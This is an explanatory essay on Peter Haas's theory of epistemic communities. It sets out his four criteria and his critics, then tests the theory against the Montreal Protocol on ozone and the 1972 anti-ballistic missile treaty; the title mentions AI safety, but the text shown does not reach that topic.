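# Epistemic communities: Peter Haas's theory of expert networks, from the ozone layer to AI safety

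## What Haas meant by an epistemic community

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who agree on how a problem works, share the values that make them want it solved, and press governments to act on their advice. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain why states sometimes cooperate on technical matters when no one would expect it from power and economic interest alone. The standard version dates from 1992, when the political scientist Peter Haas edited a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Its contributors wrote about subjects including food aid, whaling, trade in services, nuclear arms control and the ozone layer. Later writers have applied the idea to AIDS policy, European monetary union and, most recently, AI safety.

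Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, asked how officials work out their country's interest in a problem when they do not understand its technical side. Many theories of international relations took that interest as given and explained only how a state pursued it. This approach works tolerably well for a border dispute but badly for an industrial gas that may be thinning the ozone layer, because a government cannot tell whether a ban would help or hurt it until someone explains the chemistry. Haas argued that officials turn to specialists, who help define the country's interest as they explain the problem. On his account, states try to reduce uncertainty as well as to gain power and wealth.

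Governments had more specialists to turn to. Between about 1950 and 1975, the number of ministries in the world's independent countries rose from 850 to 2,500, while the number of countries only doubled. The United States government's scientific and technical staff grew from about 124,000 in 1954 to about 238,000 in 1983. But the studies of American science policy that Haas reviewed found that scientists had only slight, passing influence, and that when experts split into factions, politics tended to decide the issue. So Haas needed to explain which experts could influence policy, and when.

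The term "epistemic community" predates Peter Haas. Mai'a Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, traces the idea to Ludwik Fleck, who wrote about "thought collectives" in 1935, and to Thomas Kuhn's 1962 account of scientific communities that work within a shared paradigm. The sociologist Burkart Holzner first used the phrase itself in 1968. In international relations, Peter's father, Ernst Haas, studied groups of scientists, and Ernst's student John Ruggie used the phrase in 1975 for people who share a dominant way of looking at social reality. Peter Haas made the term more concrete, using it for a fairly small set of people whom a researcher could in principle list.

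### The four criteria

Haas reserved the term for networks whose members are acknowledged experts in some field and can speak with authority on the parts of it that matter for policy. The members may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but they share normative beliefs, causal beliefs, standards for judging whether knowledge is valid, and a common policy enterprise. *A World Economy Restored* (Ikenberry 1992) describes an imperfect example, the British and American economists in government and academia who planned the postwar monetary system, and follows their work up to the Bretton Woods agreement of 1944.

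1. Principled beliefs, the values that give members their reason to act. The economists thought that governments had a duty to prevent mass unemployment.
2. Causal beliefs, which members draw from their analysis of what produces the problems in their field, and which they use to connect possible policies with outcomes. The economists believed that the gold standard, under which countries tied their currencies to gold, had forced those with deficits into contraction and unemployment. They thought the exchange controls and currency swings of the 1930s had failed too.
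3. Notions of validity, the standards by which members decide among themselves what counts as knowledge. Ikenberry has less on this, but the economists plainly treated the years between the wars as evidence that could settle arguments. John Maynard Keynes compared the period to "an intensive laboratory experiment" in false solutions.
4. A policy enterprise, meaning a common set of practices aimed at a set of problems, presumably from a conviction that human welfare will benefit. The economists wanted convertible currencies, international agreement on changes in exchange rates, and a fund that would help governments through short-term trouble.

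### Experts, lobbies and professions

Plenty of other groups try to influence policy, and Haas separated them with a figure that sorts groups by the beliefs their members share:

| | Causal beliefs shared | Causal beliefs not shared |
|---|---|---|
| Principled beliefs shared | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| Principled beliefs not shared | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, bureaucratic agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

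A second grid in the same figure sorts groups by whether they have a consensual body of knowledge and whether their members have common interests, rather than by their beliefs. Epistemic communities again have both. Bureaucratic coalitions are now in the same cell as interest groups, since their members want the same things without agreeing on the facts.

Economists as a whole are a profession because they share methods but not political aims, though the Keynesians among them could form an epistemic community. Government agencies mostly defend their missions and budgets, but an expert from an epistemic community who takes a job in an agency will use the position to advance the community's shared project.

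Haas also distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups by how they would respond if new findings undermined the causal beliefs behind their advice. He argued that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would not. His example was whaling, where the special issue distinguished whale scientists from industry managers and environmental campaigners. If the whale population estimates were discredited, a scientist who had used them to recommend a quota would no longer have a basis for the recommendation, but a whaling company would still want to go on whaling.

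The test is hard to apply. In the same article, Haas observes that ties among members give them moral support for unpopular beliefs and make them less likely to recant. He does not reconcile this with his claim that they would withdraw. Both could be true if loyalty delays members' withdrawal until the evidence against their beliefs is strong enough. A researcher who finds experts still defending a damaged theory then cannot easily tell whether they have failed the test or are waiting for better evidence.

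### From uncertainty to lasting policy

Haas said that experts gain influence in three stages: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalization. The process starts when officials lose confidence in what they know. Habit usually keeps them from noticing gaps in their knowledge, so it often takes a crisis to make them seek help, although growing complexity can also do this. Sometimes the experts cause the shock themselves by publishing a finding that reaches the news.

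Officials face uncertainty, in Haas's fairly narrow sense, when they lack adequate information about the situation or the general knowledge to judge what different policies would do. They need someone to describe a physical or social process and what would follow from interfering with it, which better guesses about a rival government's intentions would not provide.

This kind of uncertainty also disrupts ordinary politics, which is why Haas thought experts could matter even where power usually decides outcomes. Leaders who cannot foresee a policy's effects cannot tell which allies it will win them. Standing procedures may also break down, so for a while leaders can't rely much on either power or routine to guide their decisions.

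Some officials ask for advice because they want to understand the problem. Others want a justification for something they have already decided, or somebody to blame if it goes wrong. The contributors to the special issue drew on two conflicting bodies of theory. According to one, officials defer to credible advisers, while according to the other, they defer only when the advice serves ends they already have. Haas allowed for both, and he thought that experts whom politicians consult for cover may end up moving policy in a direction the politicians never intended.

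The experts then interpret the issue for officials. They explain its causes and effects, show how it connects with other issues, and help officials see who would win or lose from a given step. Officials may then deduce an interest they did not know they had. The experts also shorten the list of options by ruling out some of them on the basis of their causal account. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

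Institutionalization follows when members take posts in regulatory agencies, advisory bodies and international secretariats, where they can write their views into procedures and treaties. Members of a network that crosses borders can do this in several countries at once, and the officials they persuade in one country may persuade their counterparts elsewhere. In *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*, Adler and Haas (1992) argued that experts' influence persists mainly through the institutions they help create. Cooperation can therefore outlast the crisis that prompted it, and even the balance of power that made it possible.

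Haas had already described something like the whole sequence in *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989), his study of the plan to protect the Mediterranean from pollution. The plan strengthened the position of a group of experts, who then redirected their governments toward new objectives. In *Epistemic Communities*, a survey of the field, Claire Dunlop (2011) treats this as an extreme case that shows the most influence experts can have. She thinks researchers who expect every community to produce an international agreement will be disappointed and should look first at what officials learned.

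### Consensus, truth and democracy

Haas wrote that epistemic communities supply consensual knowledge and do not "necessarily generate truth". People see the world through prior assumptions, expectations and language, so nobody can check a belief directly against reality. Specialists can instead apply their own tests and reach agreement, which counts as truth for the time being. Haas called his position limited constructivism. It was limited in that he believed in a real world outside the experts' descriptions and thought that beliefs about it could become more accurate over time.

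A sincere consensus can still do harm. Haas cites work on the "cult of the offensive", the faith in offensive warfare that took hold in Europe before the First World War.

The political scientist David Toke complained in 1999 that Haas presented scientists as bearers of the truth and treated environmental groups as marginal. Dunlop (2000), in *Epistemic Communities: A Reply to Toke*, answered that Toke had misread the theory. Knowledge in Haas's sense rests on agreement, which later discoveries can overturn, and the ozone scientists had campaigned on a hypothesis that nobody had yet confirmed. Dunlop's argument is the stronger one, but it implies that showing that experts persuaded a government does not show that the government was wise to listen.

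Haas also reported an older worry about democracy. Critics such as the social theorists of the Frankfurt School and the writer Lewis Mumford feared that questions of technique would crowd out questions of purpose. Others argued that handing decisions to an elite of specialists reduces the public's access to power. Some made the more practical complaint that officials who listen to a single discipline, such as engineering, make bad decisions because they miss knowledge from other disciplines.

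His answer mostly concerned bias. If every expert carried the same hidden social assumptions, experts would only mask deeper economic forces, and studying them would have little point. Haas accepted that social conditions shape technical advice to some degree, but denied that they shape all of it in the same way or permanently. He thought informed study could at least detect the distortions. One of his examples was C. Everett Koop, the US Surgeon General, who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds.

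This addresses the concern about bias better than the concern about democracy, because voters have no more control over an unbiased adviser than over a biased one. Haas says that decision makers still choose the policy in the end, but that is less reassuring if one accepts his own point that the experts draw up the options.

### How to prove influence

Experts have not influenced a government that was already going to do what they recommended, so Haas proposed a method for testing influence, which he called "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher first identifies the community's members, for instance from delegation lists or the names of people who draft background reports. Their early publications, speeches, testimony and interviews show what they believe. If they work with mathematical models, the researcher can check whether the models contain the same key variables and equations.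 The researcher then traces what members did and whom they persuaded at particular moments, looks for credible outcomes that their influence prevented, and tests other explanations for what officials decided.

He also wanted researchers to compare countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and to compare the periods before, during and after its activity. The foreclosed outcomes probably matter most, but they are the hardest to establish because they depend on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

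Dunlop found 638 works from 54 disciplines that cited Haas's article, but hardly any of them identified a community by its four shared beliefs. Most used the term loosely for any group of experts who give advice, so its popularity is weak evidence for the theory.

### Bretton Woods as a limiting case

The theory starts to run into difficulty with the monetary economists. During the war, the US State Department wanted free trade, while the British cabinet wanted to protect full employment and was considering whether to keep its system of preferential trade within the empire. When trade talks deadlocked, Treasury officials shifted the negotiations to money, where economists around Keynes in London and Harry Dexter White in Washington had found a middle ground in an open world economy managed by governments. Ikenberry thinks American dominance and British weakness are probably enough to explain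 why the postwar economy was open, but not why it also protected the welfare state, which he credits to the experts.

Yet he called them "at best, a primitive epistemic community". They had not been a group before the negotiations. Officials such as Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau brought them into government, and they developed a common identity through the work. They shared a professional outlook and policy ideas, which Ikenberry distinguishes from scientific claims about causes. Politicians adopted these ideas mainly to help build coalitions. The complexity of monetary policy gave the economists an advantage in framing the debate, but in his view the agreement succeeded because their ideas suited political needs. Haas concluded from this study that experts could reach agreement only on issues outside the main political fight, and that the distribution of power limits what any such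 network achieves.

Ikenberry says his argument would fail if the leaders already held well-developed views and hired experts who shared them, or if they would have reached much the same settlement alone. Some of his evidence comes close to the first possibility. Morgenthau recruited specialists sympathetic to the New Deal, and those who favoured the bankers' more traditional plans stayed outside the circle. But Morgenthau disliked Keynesian ideas about public spending, so he can hardly have picked these specialists for their whole programme. Politicians probably chose the kind of expert they wanted, and those experts supplied much of the settlement's design.

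Dunlop later made a category for such cases. She distinguishes "governmental" communities, whose members are selected by officials, from "evolutionary" ones, which form among researchers before the government consults them. The distinction matters when trying to prove that a community influenced policy, because officials may have picked advisers who already agreed with much of what they wanted to do.

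### Which criterion does the explaining?

After defending Haas against Toke, Dunlop objected that Haas lists his four criteria without ranking them. She contrasts this with Paul Sabatier's theory of advocacy coalitions, which singles out a "deep core" in a group's belief system. Haas seems to treat causal beliefs and notions of validity as the most important criteria, because they separate experts from lobbies, but he never works out what this implies for the other two, values and the policy enterprise.

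The gap matters because experts usually need allies. A community can bargain and join coalitions fairly easily if it can change its policy proposals without disturbing its causal beliefs, but not if the proposals are part of its core. Adler and Haas allowed that a community might take on new beliefs as its power grew, but Dunlop points out that they never considered what it could safely give up.

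One reply is that the four criteria are a definition, and the parts of a definition need not all explain the same thing. Causal beliefs and tests of validity can explain why uncertain officials listen to the community's members, since Haas describes knowledge claims backed by such tests as the members' "primary social power resource". The members' values explain why they enter politics, and their policy enterprise explains what they ask for there. Haas does not assign the criteria these roles himself, but the reading fits his account of the process.

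Dunlop has since arranged these elements differently, treating values, causal beliefs and notions of validity as the means that experts provide and the policy enterprise as the end. Officials may be unsure of the means but quite sure of the end, or the reverse, so experts have more room to influence them in some cases than in others. Putting values among the means is a little odd, since values make an end worth pursuing. Cross would rather emphasize how professional and cohesive the group is.

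These replies don't settle how to classify a network that meets some of Haas's criteria but not others. A network whose members have firm values and a clear policy aim but disagree about the causes of the problem belongs with interest groups and social movements on his grid. But experts rarely agree about everything, and Haas doesn't say how much agreement on causes is enough.

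## The ozone treaty: did scientists persuade governments?

The best-known example of an epistemic community is the group of scientists and officials who warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer. Thirteen years after the first warning, governments agreed to halve their use of these chemicals, and three years after that they agreed to give them up. Haas thinks the group strongly influenced both decisions. His critics mostly accept the sequence of events but think he has either credited the wrong people or misunderstood why the group had influence.

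### From a hypothesis to a phase-out

Manufacturers put CFCs in refrigerators, foams and spray cans because they don't burn, aren't very toxic and react with almost nothing. Because they are so unreactive, they don't break down in the lower atmosphere, and over the years they drift up into the stratosphere, where ozone (O₃) absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The ultraviolet light there is strong enough to split a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), and a loose oxygen atom then frees the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). Since the chlorine comes out unchanged, one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a less reactive compound. Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica, because clouds in the polar winter convert this stored chlorine into forms that react once the spring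 sunlight arrives.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer in June 1974, before anyone had measured such a loss. They soon called for a ban on CFC spray cans. A year later DuPont, the largest producer, promised in a full-page newspaper advertisement that if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". The sociologist Reiner Grundmann recounts in *The role of expertise in governance processes* that the company then worked hard to argue that no such evidence existed. The United States banned most CFC sprays anyway in 1978.

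After that, the case seemed to weaken. Scientists had taken the warning very seriously at first, according to the philosopher of science Maureen Christie, but measurements did not clearly show the predicted losses. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research and share information. It required no cuts and mentioned CFCs only in an annex.

Two months later Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring, which no model had predicted. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, note that Farman confidently blamed CFCs although he had no proof.

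In 1986 DuPont said it would support an international limit on the growth of CFC emissions. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to freeze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels, then cut them by 20 per cent from 1993 and by 50 per cent from 1998. At London in June 1990 governments replaced these limits with cuts of 50 per cent by 1995, 85 per cent by 1997 and 100 per cent by 2000. They also extended the controls to other chemicals and created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical article on the science in Reason, reported that the United States had brought its own deadline forward to the end of 1995.

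The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected in their 2022 assessment that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

### How Haas explains the treaty

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) drew on more than 35 interviews from 1988 to 1990 in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters. He also used files from UNEP and the US State Department. He found a community of "atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers" who gathered information, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them work out how to respond.

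UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the people Haas counted as members, lists 14, ten of them in the United States. They include Rowland, Molina, Farman and Paul Crutzen, who worked on atmospheric chemistry in Germany. The chart also lists Robert Watson, a British physicist at NASA, and Mostafa Tolba, the microbiologist who directed UNEP. The American officials include Lee Thomas, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and Richard Benedick, the diplomat who led the US negotiating team.

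With members in these posts, the community could lobby the US government partly from inside. Watson told Grundmann (*Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, 2002) that six separate ozone assessments were in circulation in the early 1980s, and that industry preferred to talk about their differences. He persuaded an international group of scientists to write a single assessment, which came out in 1986. That November the State Department set out the American position, a freeze followed by reductions of up to 95 per cent.

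Other parts of the Reagan administration disliked the idea of a treaty. Newspapers reported that the Interior Secretary, Donald Hodel, had proposed hats and sunglasses as an alternative, though Haas's informants told him that the suggestion came from someone in another department. The president eventually backed the negotiators. So the community had to win an argument inside the government, even with the head of the EPA on its side.

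DuPont's science adviser on CFCs, Mack McFarland, served on an international panel that Watson chaired. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month the panel reported that ozone was also falling over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont said it would stop making CFCs, a business worth about $600 million a year. This is probably the clearest case in the ozone story of scientific findings changing a powerful actor's mind, but it came six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

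Haas's most important claim is that by persuading the United States and DuPont, the community "changed the external environment" for other governments and firms. A British minister who doubted the chemistry still had to consider that the Americans might act alone and restrict imports, while a European manufacturer faced the risk that DuPont would develop substitutes first. On this account, scientists did not need to convince every government, because persuading the largest players gave the rest a reason to follow.

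The argument is attractive, but Haas's choice of members makes part of it easier to establish. If Thomas and Benedick belong to the community, it influenced American policy almost by definition, since making that policy was their job. Scientists persuaded the government only if the two officials acquired these beliefs from people like Watson. If they already held them when they took charge of the issue, the government had appointed officials who agreed with the scientists.

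### What the scientists agreed on in 1987

The political scientist Karen Litfin objected that the science could not have settled the matter, because scientists were still arguing about it. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994) she put more weight on "knowledge brokers", intermediaries between researchers and negotiators who choose how to present research. A review of her book, India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct* (1995), describes her difference from Haas as a greater emphasis on framing and interpretation. Litfin argues that experts' influence depends on whether their description of the problem prevails over competing ones, which an official post does not guarantee.

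She had good reason to doubt that there was a consensus. When governments signed the protocol, scientists had no accepted explanation for the Antarctic losses, and the negotiators had formally left Antarctica out of their discussions. The models of global ozone were also very sensitive to their inputs. Haas himself notes that projected harm to public health was 90 per cent higher if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year rather than 1.2 per cent. Benedick (2005) told the US Senate that the treaty had imposed real short-term costs to guard against "speculative future dangers".

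Researchers could not agree on how much ozone a given quantity of CFCs would destroy, so, according to Litfin, EPA officials talked about chlorine instead. It was agreed that CFCs stay in the air for decades and that chlorine would therefore keep building up. The agency calculated that the world would have to cut emissions by about 85 per cent just to hold concentrations steady. This made a freeze look inadequate without requiring anyone to trust a forecast of ozone loss.

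Haas can accept much of this. He never required experts to be certain, and some of Litfin's brokers were officials in the EPA offices that Haas counts as part of the community. The chlorine argument also rested on a causal belief that the experts shared, although it was narrower than a prediction of how much ozone CFCs would destroy by a given date. This suggests that members of an epistemic community may need to agree only on the step that supports their advice.

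Litfin's objection still weakens the simpler account, in which scientists reached a consensus and governments followed it. The same disputed models could have supported a decision to wait, and for a decade industry used them to argue for delay. People drew different conclusions from the uncertainty depending on whether they thought regulators or manufacturers should bear the burden of proof, a question atmospheric chemistry cannot settle.

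### Firms with something else to sell

Robert Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that chemical companies had "technological power". Governments could not eliminate CFCs without replacements and never seriously considered developing any themselves, so they depended on manufacturers to tell them what was feasible and how soon.

DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. By 1976 it had identified HFC-134a, later the leading replacement in refrigeration, and it patented a manufacturing process in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. In 1986 it revived the research programme and came out in favour of international limits. Many observers suspected that the company wanted a treaty because it would create a market in which DuPont had a head start.

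American producers had a further motive. The spray-can ban had reduced their sales at home while their European competitors carried on as before, so they complained of unfair competition. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, suggests that this may explain why they reconsidered international controls from 1986 while European firms still resisted. Five companies in four countries dominated world production, so a change of position by one could disrupt the whole industry.

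But Andersen and colleagues report that an international team working for the EPA estimated in 1987 that the substitutes would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs. Few customers would have paid that while CFCs remained legal. The prospect of profit could therefore have motivated DuPont only if it expected regulation, and it had reason to expect it largely because scientists had raised the suspicion that an apparently harmless product was dangerous. The commercial explanation of DuPont's behaviour in 1986 thus depends on scientists having alarmed regulators, though not on their having convinced the company.

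Falkner's argument is stronger for the period after 1987, which he mainly studies. DuPont and the French firm Atochem invested in both HFCs, which contain no chlorine, and HCFCs, which still deplete ozone, though less than CFCs do. Britain's ICI put more of its effort into HFCs. American and European governments then disagreed about how fast to phase out HCFCs, and most of the Europeans now wanted the stricter rules. Scientists had warned as early as 1988 that the main HCFC might soon be unacceptable, but officials keen to get replacements onto the market largely ignored them. That is hard to explain if the experts were directing policy.

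### Campaigners and coalitions

The ozone case gives some support to Toke's complaint that Haas treated environmental groups as marginal. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, helped Molina and Rowland present their findings to the press in 1974. *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021) credits a petition by the environmental lawyer Alan Miller with compelling the EPA to adopt its plan for protecting the ozone layer. In 1986, 79 European and American groups demanded a complete phase-out within ten years, more than the Montreal Protocol later required.

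American campaigners also worked in Britain, where they prompted television interviews, press articles and awkward questions in Parliament. In April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them, according to Benedick's memoir, which Grundmann quotes. The request suggests that the campaigners were having some effect.

Toke also thought that Haas took experts' access to officials for granted. Dunlop's reply seems right, since Haas made access depend on officials' uncertainty, and the ozone scientists had little access for years. Her reply on environmental groups is less complete. Haas can treat these groups as allies who carried the experts' message to the public, but it was hard to separate allies from members of the epistemic community. One scientist at a non-governmental organisation told Haas that the opponents of regulation were "Martians … with a different standard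 of values". Haas took this as evidence of how badly the opponents understood the research, though it sounds at least as much like a disagreement about values.

James Sebenius, who studies negotiation, offered a friendlier criticism in the same special issue as Haas. He suggested treating an epistemic community as a natural coalition of believers, people who want a policy adopted more than they want any material benefit from it. Like any other coalition, it has to bargain to win enough support in each decision-making body and to keep its opponents from gathering enough to block the policy.

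This fits the talks well. Before the Vienna Convention, the United States and its allies proposed a ban on aerosols, which they had largely carried out already, while the European Community proposed a limit on production capacity, which it had already adopted. In early 1987 the chairman of the negotiations thought a cut of more than 10 to 20 per cent over the next decade was unrealistic. Meanwhile, senators introduced bills that threatened trade restrictions, and Benedick told Congress that the bills had strengthened his negotiating position. The Community's rota also mattered, because a committee of the past, present and future chairs of its environment ministers drafted its position. Once Britain's turn had passed, the committee could support stricter controls, although Britain could still block them in the full body.

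None of this refutes Haas, who had mentioned the "capture of various decision-making channels" among the community's strategies. Sebenius needs the shared beliefs to explain why an American diplomat, a NASA physicist and an Egyptian microbiologist ended up on the same side. But his approach also explains why the final number was 50 per cent, which Haas's does not explain very well. The number lay between what the Americans had asked for and what the Europeans had been willing to give, and nobody had derived it from the chemistry.

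### Why more consensus did less for the climate

Grundmann (2006), in *Ozone and climate*, argues that governments agreed to ambitious controls on CFCs while the science was uncertain, and to much weaker controls on greenhouse gases despite a broad scientific consensus. If agreement among experts produced cooperation, climate policy should have been the easier of the two. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries promised to reduce emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels. Scientists working with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had estimated that stabilising the climate would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by more than 60 per cent.

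In his 2002 paper, Grundmann went further and denied that the ozone scientists had been an epistemic community before the joint assessments began. He saw instead a few outspoken advocates, above all Rowland, whom many colleagues considered an extremist until the Antarctic losses made him look prescient. He argued that the founders of the IPCC had drawn the wrong lesson when they built an institution to produce consensus, and that climate scientists became more reluctant to campaign, which left the public argument to sceptics.

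Haas doubted early on that climate would follow the ozone pattern. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* recounts that in 1990 he pointed to American resistance, the cost of action and the unequal distribution of that cost between countries. He later added that governments had designed the IPCC partly to regain control over the scientists. Member governments elect its chair, for instance, so they can keep out an effective advocate. He made the first argument seven years before Kyoto, so it was not an excuse for a failed prediction. The second poses more of a problem for the theory. If a consensus counts only when experts reach it independently of governments, researchers need a way to measure independence that doesn't depend on whether the experts succeeded.

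Grundmann's later work also weakens his comparison. In 2002 he rejected the idea that ozone was the simple case and climate the complex one. By 2018 he was calling ozone a "tame" problem, with a clear technical solution that the main firms could afford, and climate a "wicked" one, with no agreed solution or measure of success. In 2002 he had also said that a highly visible network decided the ozone debate by alarming the world's public, but he later described public involvement in that debate as relatively low. If the later view is right, the two cases differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show how much consensus matters. The comparison does show that consensus is not enough when the remedy is expensive and powerful countries object.

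### Timing and stringency

Scientists' influence is easiest to see in the timing. People on the ground could not have noticed the harm from CFCs and traced it to a spray can, so without Molina and Rowland the issue would probably not have reached governments' agendas in the 1970s. Farman's report made it urgent ten years later. DuPont had known about a leading substitute since 1976, so commercial interest alone does not explain why the company and governments all began to move between 1985 and 1987.

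Scientists' influence on how strict the cuts were varied from one agreement to the next. In 1987 the experts made governments willing to consider large cuts, but negotiators arrived at the figure of 50 per cent by bargaining. By 1990 the evidence of ozone loss was much stronger and manufacturers were close to selling replacements for CFCs. Either development might have been enough to tighten the treaty, but governments would have found it hard to agree on a complete phase-out by 2000 without both.

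Haas recommended comparing countries, but that does not settle how much credit the experts deserve, because it cannot separate the scientists' influence from the firms' interests. Most of the community's members worked in the United States, which pushed hardest for controls but was also home to DuPont and to an industry that had already lost most of its aerosol market. Evidence of DuPont's internal reasoning in 1986 would help. Haas did not interview the company's executives until July 1988, four months after it had publicly given science as its reason for abandoning CFCs. By then they had a strong incentive to remember the decision that way.

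## Nuclear arms control: how an American idea became a treaty

Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) are designed to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do almost entirely without them, although both had spent years developing them. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the idea behind this agreement to a network of American strategists and scientists.

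Nuclear arms control is a harder case for Haas's theory than the ozone layer. Governments seem least likely to defer to outsiders on national security, and the arms control experts also had much less evidence. Farman could measure the ozone over Antarctica, but no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. Adler argues that leaders' expectations of such a war therefore came from causal theories and abstract models.

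### Why a shield can look like a threat

Suppose countries A and B each have 100 missiles in underground silos. Each missile carries one warhead, and a missile fired at a silo destroys it four times out of five. If A fires all its missiles first, it destroys about 80 of B's, and B can fire the other 20 at A's cities. A would lose far more than it could gain, so it doesn't attack, and B holds back for the same reason.

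Now suppose A puts 20 interceptors around its cities and all of them work. If B attacks at full strength, 80 of its 100 missiles still get through. But if A strikes first, the interceptors stop everything B has left. The shield is therefore most useful to A when A attacks first, and B knows this. In a crisis, B might fire early to avoid losing its missiles, and A, expecting that, might fire even earlier.

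B can also respond by building 20 more missiles. It then has 40 left after A's attack, and 20 of them reach A's cities. Both countries have spent a lot of money to get back to where they started.

| Situation | B's missiles left after A strikes first | Missiles that reach A's cities |
|---|---|---|
| No defences | 20 | 20 |
| A defends its cities with 20 interceptors | 20 | 0 |
| A defends its cities, and B adds 20 missiles | 40 | 20 |
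| B defends its silos with 20 interceptors, and A has none | 36 | 36 |

The last row shows that defending silos has the opposite effect from defending cities. B's interceptors stop 20 of A's missiles, the other 80 destroy 64 silos, and B has more left to retaliate with. So on this theory, both rivals gain if they agree to leave their cities open to attack while keeping their retaliatory forces safe.

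The arithmetic leaves out wars that start by accident, in which even a poor defence might save millions of people. Supporters of missile defence pressed this objection, which the model can't resolve because it covers only calculated decisions by governments.

### A network of factions

Many of the strategists worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California whose main customer was the US Air Force. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician there, studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and missiles before they could be launched. The economist Thomas Schelling used game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to argue that enemies could share an interest in restraint.

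The scientists were mostly physicists who had worked on radar or the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Several of them joined the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower set up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. One member, the engineer Jerome Wiesner, had just directed the staff of a government study on protecting Americans in a nuclear war. He wrote that the study convinced him such protection "was not really feasible". Scientists in these circles did not oppose defence on principle, since in 1951 a group including at least 20 physicists from MIT had concluded that the country could and should defend itself against Soviet bombers.

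Strategists and scientists met on government panels, at summer studies and, around 1960, in seminars at Harvard and MIT. Some of the scientists wanted disarmament and, as Adler notes, accepted arms control as a temporary measure, while many strategists wanted to keep nuclear weapons and make deterrence safer. Adler describes the network as several factions with common ground against their rivals, including theorists who thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war.

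The factions split openly in 1969, when President Nixon asked Congress to pay for Safeguard, a system meant mainly to protect missile silos. Wiesner and many other scientists opposed it, and they came within one vote of stopping it in the Senate. Wohlstetter campaigned for it, as did Donald Brennan, who had edited one of the network's founding books. Both sides agreed that retaliatory forces had to survive an attack, but they disagreed about how many would survive without Safeguard, whether the system would work, and whether it would be expanded to protect cities.

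Wohlstetter accused his opponents of making calculation errors. In 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America, a professional body for this kind of analysis, largely sided with him, although his opponents denied that it had any right to judge them. The dispute poses a problem for Haas's criterion of shared notions of validity, because the experts could not agree on who should apply the tests of validity, and the policy of the side that lost the review prevailed a year later.

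Cross argues that epistemic communities vary in strength, and that a cohesive, professional one is more likely to influence policy. She proposes judging cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, and whether they share professional norms and a common culture. A cohesive group can survive disagreements on substance because its members have practice in settling them.

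The arms controllers of the early 1960s score well on cohesion. Many had served in the same wartime laboratories, and they met often in small groups. But they won their treaty in 1972, soon after their worst public quarrel. Cross could reply, probably rightly, that their ideas had already taken hold in the government by then. Anyone testing her hypothesis therefore has to decide, before looking at the outcome, when to measure cohesion.

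### From seminar to government policy

Adler describes the idea's history as a kind of evolution. Experts produce new ideas (innovation), politicians adopt some of them (selection), the chosen ideas spread to other groups and countries (diffusion), and institutions then retain them. Politicians can adopt an idea because it suits somebody in power, so its success doesn't show that it is true.

Selection began in earnest under President Kennedy. He made Wiesner his science adviser, and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, hired analysts from RAND. In 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave the experts a permanent base. According to Adler, most senior officers found the new theories odd, partly because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet forces.

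The experts did not always win. In January 1967 McNamara brought the past and present White House science advisers and the Pentagon's research chiefs to President Johnson, and all of them advised against trying to defend the population from a Soviet attack. In a speech that September, McNamara explained why such a defense would only accelerate the arms race, but he also announced a smaller system against China. Johnson had an election coming and probably did not want Republicans to accuse him of leaving the country undefended.

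The political scientist Ronald Krebs doubts that experts often persuade governments on such matters. According to Cross, he argues that experts may dominate technical questions, including the details of how to use military force, but that on the basic issues persuasion is "a rare and contingent outcome". He also asks whether experts simply express their country's strategic interests or their own.

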